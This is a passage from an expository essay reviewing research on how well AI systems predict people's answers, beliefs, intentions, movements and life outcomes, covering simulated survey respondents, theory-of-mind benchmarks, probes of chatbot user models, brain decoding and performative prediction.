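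Models can do better on some questions. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of people's answers before anyone had responded. Choi and colleagues also found that their models captured group tendencies reasonably well. When given people's real earlier answers, the models correctly identified in 72% to 86% of cases whether a given characteristic made people more or less willing to pay, but they were poor at predicting what any one person would pay.

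Opinion polls have to show how many people hold each view, not just which view is most common. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that AI-generated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A model would make both errors if it always gave the most likely answer for each type of person. For example, if 60% of retired people and 40% of students support a policy, such a model would show every retired person supporting it and every student opposing it.

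The same narrowing of variety distorts predictions about experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers show two groups different messages and compare their answers. Ye and colleagues say that simulations of such experiments often get the direction of an effect right but severely exaggerate its size. They cite a 2026 Nature paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues on how well language models predict experimental results.

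The exaggeration follows from how researchers measure an effect. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation within the groups.

Suppose people who read one message rate a policy 4.5 out of 7 on average, people who read another rate it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The standardized effect is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If a model predicts both averages perfectly but its simulated people hardly differ from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the effect becomes 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, which is five times too large.

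Ye and colleagues found errors of this kind when they simulated 15 experiments that they had kept out of Chiron's training. The average error in d was between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three leading general models and 0.22 for Chiron. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. In one experiment, each of the general models produced the same answer for every simulated participant in a pair of groups. Chiron also got the direction of the effect right in 90% of comparisons, compared with 79% to 83% for the general models.

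Chiron predicted fewer effects than the other models, so it missed more of the real ones. In 53 comparisons, it correctly identified 20 of the effects that were statistically significant in people, while the other models identified 29 to 31. But Chiron also correctly predicted no significant effect in 14 comparisons, while the others did so in only 2 to 5. A model that predicts that nearly every message will work will catch most of the real effects, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether a campaign is worth running. It may still be useful to an advertiser who has already decided to run one and only needs to know which of two slogans works better.

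Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, found a similar contrast between groups and individuals. A chatbot gave 1,648 people versions of six classic decision problems. In one, people saw the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes, which can change which restaurant they choose. Given each person's demographic details and earlier conversation with the chatbot, language models reproduced the overall effect of wording and mental effort on people's choices, but their accuracy on individuals was mixed. As with other classic problems, the models may have learned the overall pattern from published studies.

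### Whether stronger models predict people better

General progress in AI has not reliably made models better at predicting people. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Their best correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is based on an older Llama model or because the questions were in an unfamiliar format. Pilli and Nallur found that models in the GPT-4 family predicted people's decisions more accurately than GPT-5 did. In the tests of Chiron, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were at most 4 points more accurate than untrained Qwen at predicting individuals, and they exaggerated experimental effects more than Qwen did.

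Ye and colleagues blame the way companies turn language models into chatbots. Developers reward a chatbot for answers that people judge helpful and acceptable, which pushes it towards typical, sensible answers. Real people often give mistaken, inconsistent or rude answers, and a chatbot that has learned to avoid such answers will have trouble predicting them. This would also explain why the twins made too few factual mistakes and varied too little.

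If this explanation is right, the weak results reflect how companies train chatbots more than how predictable people are. Chiron is some evidence for it, since it started from a model less accurate than its leading rivals and overtook them after training on people's answers. A company that wanted to predict its users would have good reason to do the same. Current models might also score higher in Choi's study, which used GPT-4o and two open models from about the same period, and on HugAgent, where the best model in the results dates from 2025.

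### Comparisons with human judges

A model that predicts people poorly may still predict them better than other people do. Most of these studies cannot show whether it does, because they compare models only with each other or with simple guesses.

In the best-known comparison with human judges, published in 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used people's Facebook Likes to predict how they had rated their own personalities. They also asked people's friends, relatives, spouses and colleagues to rate them. Given 10 Likes, the software came closer to a person's own ratings than a typical colleague did, and given 300, it came closer than a typical spouse. But the software had learned from many other people's Likes and self-ratings, while the spouses were giving their own opinions. A husband whose wife thinks she is tidier than she is may rate her correctly and still score worse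 than software that predicts her own rating. The study is also weaker evidence on whether software or a spouse would better predict a particular act.

A more recent paper, *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025), compared human raters' and language models' predictions of what people do. It used data from four studies of apps that help people quit smoking or look after their mental health. The raters and models read the same short descriptions of users, such as someone who is confident about quitting but does not think it very important. They then predicted how much effort each user would put into an activity after, for example, receiving feedback from a person, and how the user's confidence and motivation would change. Users reported most of these measures themselves, including effort.

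The best models were about as accurate as the human raters. Several models were more accurate on the study of human feedback, but on two of the other studies, no model matched the raters at predicting how users' states would change. The researchers tested five open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B, and did not test the leading commercial models. The raters were limited too, as they were volunteers and students who knew nothing about the users beyond the descriptions. Some said afterwards that they would have needed to know more.

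Strangers also did worse than machines at predicting ratings of photographs (in the experiment by Abe and colleagues) and whether contestants on *Golden Balls* would cooperate. So there is reasonably good evidence that AI can match or beat strangers at some narrow predictions. The evidence that it can match or beat friends and family is much weaker, and they can draw on years of shared experience that no one has written down. In a fairer contest, a person's closest friend and a current model would each use all the information they have about her to predict what she will do over the next month.

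Collecting more data on how people actually respond may improve predictions more than finding a better judge. Albers and colleagues found that 40 to 200 real observations of how users responded to an action were enough to predict its effects better than any of the models or human raters could. An app with thousands of users can collect that many quickly. It could then predict their responses better than a thoughtful person or a powerful chatbot could, even if it used only simple statistics and didn't understand them at all.

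## How well AI infers beliefs, feelings and intentions

Loewith's claim covers people's thoughts, beliefs, feelings and plans as well as their actions. To test whether a model can infer what someone has in mind, most researchers write short stories about invented characters, because the writer can decide what each character believes. Good scores on these stories are some evidence that a model could also infer what real people have in mind, but real people's beliefs are rarely described in a short text.

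### False beliefs

The story of Sally and her marble is a false-belief test, in which the task is to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. In another classic version, the experimenter shows a child that a tube of sweets has pencils inside, then asks what a friend who hasn't looked will think it contains. The correct answer is sweets, but young children tend to say pencils.

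Language models now almost perfectly solve simple false-belief problems, which test whether they can tell what a character wrongly believes. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such problems, about as many as six-year-olds do. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. It gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was, and 0% to the one where it really was. Adults given the same problem in an earlier study gave the true location too high a probability because they knew the object was there, a bias called the curse of knowledge.

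GPT-5's answers were therefore better than people's, but they would not reliably predict what people would have said. Predicting what a negotiator will do, for example, may require predicting the negotiator's mistakes about the other people involved.

Other tests cover intentions and hints. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives the example of a friend who tells someone standing beside a closed window that it's a bit hot, because she wants them to open it. Nguyen's review of this research, *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that GPT-4 was comparable to adults at detecting irony and following false beliefs. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes another collection of tasks on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

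### Beliefs about beliefs

Higher-order tests involve beliefs about other beliefs, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". Suppose Tom hides an engagement ring in his coat and Mia finds it. Tom sees her find it, but she doesn't notice him. Tom now knows that Mia knows about the ring, while Mia thinks he believes she doesn't know. Keeping track of what she thinks he believes helps to predict that she will act surprised when he proposes.

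The best-known result on these tests is fairly old. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) ran the tests in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* on GPT-4 in January 2024. They wrote seven short stories and asked whether statements about the characters were true or false. A statement's "order" is the number of mental states involved, including the reader's own, so "I think that you believe" is second-order. More than 29,000 people in the UK each judged one statement.

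| Order | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 90% |

Street and colleagues say that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at order 6, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test. They used only 14 different statements for each order, presenting each statement in four ways. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and people was at order 5, where people did better. The human scores also reflect the majority's answer to each statement, so a statement that 60% of people judged correctly counted as entirely correct. A typical individual would presumably have scored lower than the table suggests.

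A more serious problem is that many questions with deeply nested wording have simple answers. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and saw each other watching, the answer is just where the cake is now.

You and colleagues measure the real difficulty by counting events. For a question that names *k* people, let *s*₁ be the latest event that settles what Amy thinks, *s*₂ the latest one that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. The "effective order" is

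r = the number of different events among *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ.

In the cake example, one event determines the answer, so r is 1 even though the question names four people. When You and colleagues checked an existing set of 120 fourth-order questions, only 2.5% had an effective order of four. In the stories by Street and colleagues, the sixth-order statements had an average effective order of 2. Some of those stories also state a nested belief outright, so answering doesn't require inferring it.

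You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and gave them to four models from 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Many wrong answers from two smaller models were correct answers to a shallower question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks.

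Letting the models reason at length before answering greatly raised their average on fourth-order questions, to 60.5%. People got only 6.7% of these questions right, but this was a small pilot with three stories, and the participants could not reread the text, while the models had it in front of them. It's a reasonable guess that people with a pencil and plenty of time would do much better. Few everyday predictions need four layers anyway.

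Reasoning at length has not helped on every test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models not trained to reason. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1 did much better once researchers removed the multiple-choice options. Reasoning may have helped so much in the test by You and colleagues partly because its questions were open-ended.

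### Whether familiar wording explains the scores

A model may have learned the usual answers to stories like Sally's rather than how to work them out, as it may have with famous psychology experiments. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested this in 2023 by making small changes to the classic problems. In one, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". The character looking at the bag can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 answered that the character would believe it held chocolate.

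Critics took this as evidence that the models were matching a pattern. Another possible explanation is that the models failed to work out that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which spelling out such physical implications resolved many of the errors. If that explanation is right, part of the weakness was in reasoning about objects, which a model could be bad at without being bad at reasoning about beliefs.

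Looking inside models gives more direct evidence. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced which parts of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, affect its answers to false-belief stories. They found one group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer. The model also used these components for stories about out-of-date photographs, which show where an object used to be, and for tasks that use no natural language.

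This counts against simple memorisation, because the same process works on very different material, and it suggests that the model has no mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. But for predicting people, it makes little difference whether a system treats a false belief as a belief or as something like an old photograph, as long as it gets the answer right in unfamiliar situations.

### From knowing a belief to predicting an action

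A system can answer questions about what someone believes without using those answers to predict what that person will do. *Position* (2024) calls the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind, and argues that most tests measure only the first.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows the gap with a test built on 1,147 stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The AI has to say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two options, so random guessing would score 50%.

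| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character lacked the information, but often predicted that she would act as if she had it. Its score on the last question was worse than chance, which suggests a consistent error rather than random mistakes. It seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows instead of what she knows.

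A good reply to this criticism is that the models often had the information they needed but didn't use it. Gu and colleagues found that models did much better when the prompt included their own earlier answer about what the character knew. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a similar improvement in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 28.9% to 63.2%. A developer could fix much of this problem by having the model state what a person knows before it predicts what they will do. The fix is less complete for judgments of whether an action was reasonable, where GPT-4o scored only 42.2% after a reminder.

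Recent models also look better on tests that require action. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to make characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending people from room to room. For instance, to make Liam wrongly believe that a mug is in the kitchen, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. But its success varied more than people's did between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, even though the tasks had the same structure. Both models and people were less successful at producing false beliefs than true ones.

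In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each model played someone with a particular job, such as a nurse or a pilot, and some of the words related to those jobs. In one version, only the first player knew both jobs. Its sensible choice was the word linked to the second player's job, because the second player knew only their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this choice in nearly every game, while most of the other 13 models made it in about 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. The models were anticipating another language model, which may be easier or harder than anticipating a person.

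### How an assistant models its user

A chatbot's user model is what it stores or infers about the person using it. The simplest kind is a list of notes. An assistant with a memory saves facts from earlier conversations, such as where the user works, and the software adds them to the model's input before it replies. Users can often view and delete these notes.

Assistants also infer things from the wording of a conversation. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of chats, with language models playing both the users and the assistants. The researchers counted how often an assistant said something about the user's state of mind, such as that the user seemed to have a good plan. When the simulated user had a neurotic personality, the share of messages in which the assistant did this rose by 7.7 percentage points. The assistants were evidently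 responding to how the users wrote. The experiment didn't measure whether their remarks were correct, and simulated users can't show how often an assistant would be right about a real one.

Other inferences never appear in the assistant's replies. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a small program called a probe to find information in them. If **h** is the list of numbers at some point in the conversation, a probe can estimate the probability that the user is, say, a university graduate as

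P(graduate) = σ(**w** · **h** + b),

where **w** and b are learned from examples, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe works well on new conversations, the information is present in the model's internal numbers, whether or not the chatbot ever mentions it.

Yida Chen and colleagues used this method in 2024 to build a dashboard that showed users a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as they talked to it. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on the kind of conversation they were trained on. Nguyen reports that they averaged 80% on real human conversations and became more accurate as conversations went on. Users could also change an estimate. The software then added a multiple of a suitable list of numbers to **h**, and the chatbot's answers changed accordingly. This is evidence that the chatbot was using the information,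 since a probe alone might detect something that has no effect on the chatbot's replies.

Nguyen describes similar work on beliefs, in which probes identified what characters in a story believed. Altering the internal numbers that the probes read significantly changed the model's answers to false-belief questions. Together, these experiments show that language models can form and use a picture of the person they are talking to. The attributes in the dashboard were broad, though, and knowing that someone is a graduate in her forties is very different from knowing what she intends to do tomorrow.

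### Personal attributes from ordinary text

People reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at many junctions. This example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2023), in which Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could infer the age, sex, location, birthplace, education, income, occupation and relationship status of 520 Reddit users from their comments.

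GPT-4's first guess about a writer's personal attributes was right about 85% of the time. Nguyen notes that models could still infer these attributes after software had anonymised the text, presumably because anonymisers remove names and places more reliably than habits of speech. Staab and colleagues estimated that using the model cost about a hundredth as much as employing people to do the same work.

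But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at this than people are. The correct answers came from human readers, who had worked them out from the same comments using search engines and information about where each comment appeared. The study therefore included only attributes that a person could infer. The average also combines easy questions, such as someone's sex, with harder ones, such as their birthplace, which has far more likely answers.

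The greater change is in scale. A determined stranger could always have spent an evening reading someone's old posts, but nobody could have done this for millions of people. GPT-4 is also well behind current models, and systems such as Chiron infer psychological traits as well as demographic facts.

### Anticipating plans in games

Games offer a cleaner test of intentions, because each player soon finds out what the other was planning. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two games to compare several models with 251 people. In one, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee gains by shirking only if the employer doesn't inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that anticipated how they would react to its earlier choices.

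GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did much worse at first, earning an average of 18.5 points per round. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 27.8, also level with people. As with the story about mouldy crisps, the model had an ability it didn't use unless prompted.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents who reasoned to different depths. An opponent who expects you to repeat rock will play paper. One who expects you to anticipate paper and play scissors will play rock. GPT-5 adapted to each opponent's depth and did better than people. But both games used algorithms as opponents and gave feedback after every round. The results show that GPT-5 can learn how far ahead an opponent is thinking, but not that it knows in advance how far ahead people think.

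A guessing game tests that more directly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects others to do that picks 22. After *k* steps, the choice is

50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*,

which shrinks towards 0. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's classic 1995 experiment, people's average first choice was about 37, so the best choice against them would have been about 24. A player who assumed that everyone else was perfectly logical would have picked 0 and lost.

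In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues had chatbots play versions of this game against opponents described to them in words. The chatbots adjusted their choices to the description, but most of them chose lower numbers than people had in the original experiments, as if they expected others to think more steps ahead than people usually do. Even in the simplest case, with only two players, the chatbots failed to use the strategy of choosing 0, which can never lose because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number.

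Their mistake resembles the digital twins' tendency to answer factual questions correctly when the people they represented did not. In both cases, the model overestimates how well people reason. The error would matter most in a first encounter, since a system that plays many rounds against the same person can learn from the results.

### Decoding thoughts from brain recordings

All these methods infer thoughts from what people write or do, whereas brain decoding infers them from measurements of the brain. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed the gist of stories from the brain activity of three people. Each person had listened to recorded stories for about 16 hours in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain.

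The researchers used those hours to learn how each person's brain responded to different words. Then, as the person listened to a new story, a language model proposed continuations, and the software kept the ones whose predicted brain responses best matched the real one. Blood flow changes too slowly to reveal individual words, so the language model had to fill in much of the detail. The output often had the right meaning in different words. The method also worked to some extent when people silently imagined telling a story or watched films without sound.

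Brain decoding depended heavily on the person's cooperation. A decoder trained on one person's brain recordings did very poorly on another's, and people could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025, Tang and Huth adapted an existing decoder to a new person with about an hour of recordings, but that person still had to lie motionless in a scanner.

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. Also in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford worked with four people with severe paralysis who already had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The researchers decoded sentences that participants imagined saying, drawn from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% accuracy. They also detected some numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, though nobody had asked them to put the numbers into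 words. To keep such thoughts private, the researchers added a password that participants had to imagine before decoding began.

These systems decode language that someone is hearing or forming in their head at that moment. Neither has been shown to detect a belief the person isn't thinking about, or to tell whether a sentence in someone's head is a plan, a memory or a song lyric. AI can learn far more about most people from the messages they have already sent than from their brains, since very few will ever have an implant or spend hours in a scanner.

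## Why people may stay hard to predict

AI's best results at predicting people come mostly from survey answers and short experiments. Researchers have done much worse at predicting what happens in people's lives. Their results are the most direct evidence against the premise that machines can predict people from information they can get.

### Life outcomes

The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a study that has followed thousands of American children since their birth around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years. They also learned how half of the families were doing when the child was 15. For the other half, 160 teams tried to predict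 six outcomes, including the child's school grades, whether the family had faced eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job.

The organisers scored each set of predictions as

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average. A simple model did nearly as well with just four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

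Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, have since extended the test to 484 outcomes in the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using standard methods rather than language models. The median R² was 0.03, and using only the most informative fact usually gave almost the same result. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including the teenager's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). These tend to change slowly or regularly, so earlier records predict them well.

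To find out why the predictions of grades had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide a model's error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he was doing his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. The records ended when he was nine, so no model could have learned this from them.

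However, this kind of error is irreducible only for a given set of data. A system that could see how Charles spent his school day might well have predicted his bad term. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be an exception to the general pattern. An AI assistant that someone talks to every day could make such predictions. But more facts about each person can increase the learning error, because a model then needs many more people to learn what each combination of facts means.

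Even data on millions of people may not be enough. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report a 2024 contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some of the 147 researchers trained models on a survey with known outcomes for 987 people, and some on government records of about 4 million. The organisers used a score called F1:

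F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of predicted parents who had a child, and recall is the share of actual parents the model identified. The best model scored 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the government records. A language model fine-tuned on the records scored 0.57. The survey and the records covered groups with different birth rates, so the scores are not directly comparable. But when both models predicted the same people, the model built on the records still did no better.

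The survey's main advantage was its question about whether people intended to have a child. A model that used only the answer to this question scored 0.64. An AI system that people confide in could also learn their intentions, but much of its accuracy would then come from their own forecasts. Chance also limits accuracy, because people who try to conceive may or may not succeed in time. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and estimated that the best possible score on the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, so better data or methods could improve on 0.76.

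A newer result is more favourable to AI. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given someone's life so far, the model correctly predicted both the next recorded event, such as a marriage or a new job, and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. Most of the improvement was in the timing, since the language model got the type of event right 61.6% of the time and the conventional model 58.2%. Some events are also easy to predict from the one before. For example, the next event recorded after the start of military service is almost always its end.

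### Everyday movements

People's movements look far more predictable than their life outcomes. Song (2010) and three colleagues, in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used three months of phone records to estimate which phone mast 45,000 people were near in each hour. They measured the uncertainty about a typical person's location as an entropy of 0.8 bits. This is the same uncertainty as choosing at random among 2^0.8, or about 1.74, places. They then calculated the highest accuracy that any method could reach, Π, from

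S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where S is the entropy, N is the number of places the person visits, and H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a given prediction will be right. For someone who visits 64 places, an entropy of about 0.8 gives a Π of about 93%.

This is an estimate of what a perfect method could do, and *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can observe the true limit directly in real data. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* reports that actual models have reached only 10% to 15% on similar data. But on the phone records, simply guessing that people were wherever they usually were at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% of the time at night.

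Much of this accuracy comes from people staying where they are. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) estimated that predictions of where people go next could be right only about 71% of the time at most. One reason the next place is hard to predict is that people often go somewhere new. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) found that 20% to 25% of moves were to places the person had not visited before in the data.

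Recent language models also have difficulty predicting where people will go next. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the movements of 1,000 residents of Shenzhen and asked it to pick each person's next destination from 100 places. It was right 5.6% of the time with no record of earlier days and 18.5% of the time with six days of records. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference. However, six days is a short record, and predicting which shop someone will visit is harder than predicting the neighbourhood.

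People can therefore be predictable in their routines but unpredictable in the larger events of their lives. Someone who sleeps at home nearly every night is easy to locate at 3 a.m. tomorrow, but whether she will lose her job in six years depends on many things that haven't happened yet. High accuracy also means little when an event is rare, as with GPT-4's predictions about smoking. In the Dutch records, guessing that nobody would have a child was right 85% of the time and the best model was right about 87% of the time, although the model did identify most of the people who had one.

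Routine cases may matter more for Loewith's claim, because a company can profit from predicting what someone will click on or buy today. The difficulty of predicting life outcomes doesn't give people an advantage over AI at predicting each other, since they face the same missing information and chance events. But it limits how accurately AI can predict people. If even the best predictor of people is often wrong, people could stay ahead without predicting AI perfectly.

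### Acting on new ideas

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that AI's predictions depend on past data, while people can act on theories that the data do not yet support. Felin and Mari Sako make the same case in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), using Airbnb as their example. When Airbnb's founders proposed that travellers stay in strangers' homes, investors and hotel experts saw no evidence that the idea would work. The founders believed the idea would work if they could help strangers trust each other, and they ran experiments to produce the missing evidence.

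Part of this argument is out of date. Felin and Sako cite tests in which language models failed at simple puzzles, such as continuing a sequence in a rearranged alphabet, and conclude that AI fails at new tasks. But AI systems can now propose new ideas and test them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write programs and keeps the ones that work best, found a method of multiplying certain grids of numbers that needed fewer steps than a well-known method from 1969. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so they are not limited to repeating solutions from their training data.

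Having new ideas is different from predicting who else will have them. Even a machine that could have invented Airbnb might not have known that two flatmates in San Francisco were about to try it. The founders' idea left little evidence until they discussed it or acted on it. A system that could read their messages might have predicted that they would try, but their success would have been much harder to predict. Human experts also failed to predict that success, so the example shows that people can be unpredictable, but not that people predict better than AI.

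The argument also applies to only a small part of what people do, because people rarely start unusual companies. But it extends beyond entrepreneurs. Stafford points out that people change with experience, so even a good record of what someone did last time may not show what they will do in the same situation now.

### Defying a prediction

People who know what a machine predicts they will do can deliberately do something else. In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle. Someone whose main aim was to prove a predictor wrong would do the opposite of whatever it announced. Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret would not solve the problem, because the person could have the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor, and could then work out the prediction herself and defy it.

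David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the two parties cannot both have enough time to calculate. To predict her, the predictor has to work out the result of her reasoning. To defy the predictor, she has to work out the result of its reasoning and then do the opposite. Suppose, to simplify, that each can do this only by repeating all of the other's steps. If the predictor needs time *P* and she needs time *D*, then

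*P* ≥ *D* and *D* > *P*,

which is impossible. A predictor might have enough time to predict a particular person, and a person might have enough time to defy a particular predictor. But Scriven's argument needs both to have enough time against each other.

If Lewis and Richardson are right, whether a person can stay unpredictable depends partly on who can calculate more, which may favor a powerful AI system. Most people also could not replicate the system's predictions. They can ask a public chatbot to predict what they will do, but they can't run a company's private model on everything the company knows about them.

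A machine can sometimes predict a person who defies predictions, as long as it keeps the prediction secret. Suppose Dana is choosing between tea and coffee, and always has the opposite of whatever she hears the machine predict. No announced prediction can be right. But if she has tea when she hears no prediction, the machine can write "tea" in a sealed envelope and be right, because the prediction doesn't affect her choice. She could toss a coin to make herself harder to predict, but her determination to defy the machine doesn't help if she can't work out what is in the envelope.

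Dana's defiance also makes her easy to steer. Anyone who knows about it can get her to drink coffee by announcing that she will have tea. The announcement is wrong, but the person who made it has correctly predicted her reaction.

A public prediction of a quantity can sometimes come true even when people react to it. Suppose a traffic app forecasts a delay of *x* minutes, and enough drivers stay at home in response that the real delay is 60 − *x*/2 minutes. If the app forecasts 40 minutes, the delay will be 40 minutes. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that forecasters can allow for people's reactions to public forecasts in this way.

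### Making people more predictable

A system can also become more accurate by changing people's behaviour. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of predictions that affect what they predict in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They define a model's error, or "performative risk", as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ).

θ is the model's settings, and D(θ) is the pattern of behaviour that results from using a model with those settings. z is one person's data, ℓ is the penalty for an error in predicting it, and E is the average. Because θ affects both the predictions and the behaviour, the formula covers cases like the music service that becomes more accurate by narrowing a listener's taste.

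Suppose that 60% of a music app's users prefer song A to song B, and the app predicts that everyone will choose A. It is right 60% of the time. If the app then puts A at the top of the screen and 90% of users choose it, its accuracy rises to 90%, although it has learned nothing about anyone. Comparing the app's accuracy with the base rate, the share of users who choose A, would show this, because the base rate has also risen to 90%.

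Developers often retrain a model as people's behaviour changes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable result if people don't react too strongly to the model. The model's settings are then the best ones for predicting the behaviour it has produced, but that behaviour may be bad for people. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) examines a game in which a group faces a shared risk and its members decide whether to trust forecasts of what the group will do. In this game, searching for stable and accurate forecasts was likely to lead to the worst outcome for the group. For instance, a forecast that too few people will cooperate could come true by discouraging cooperation.

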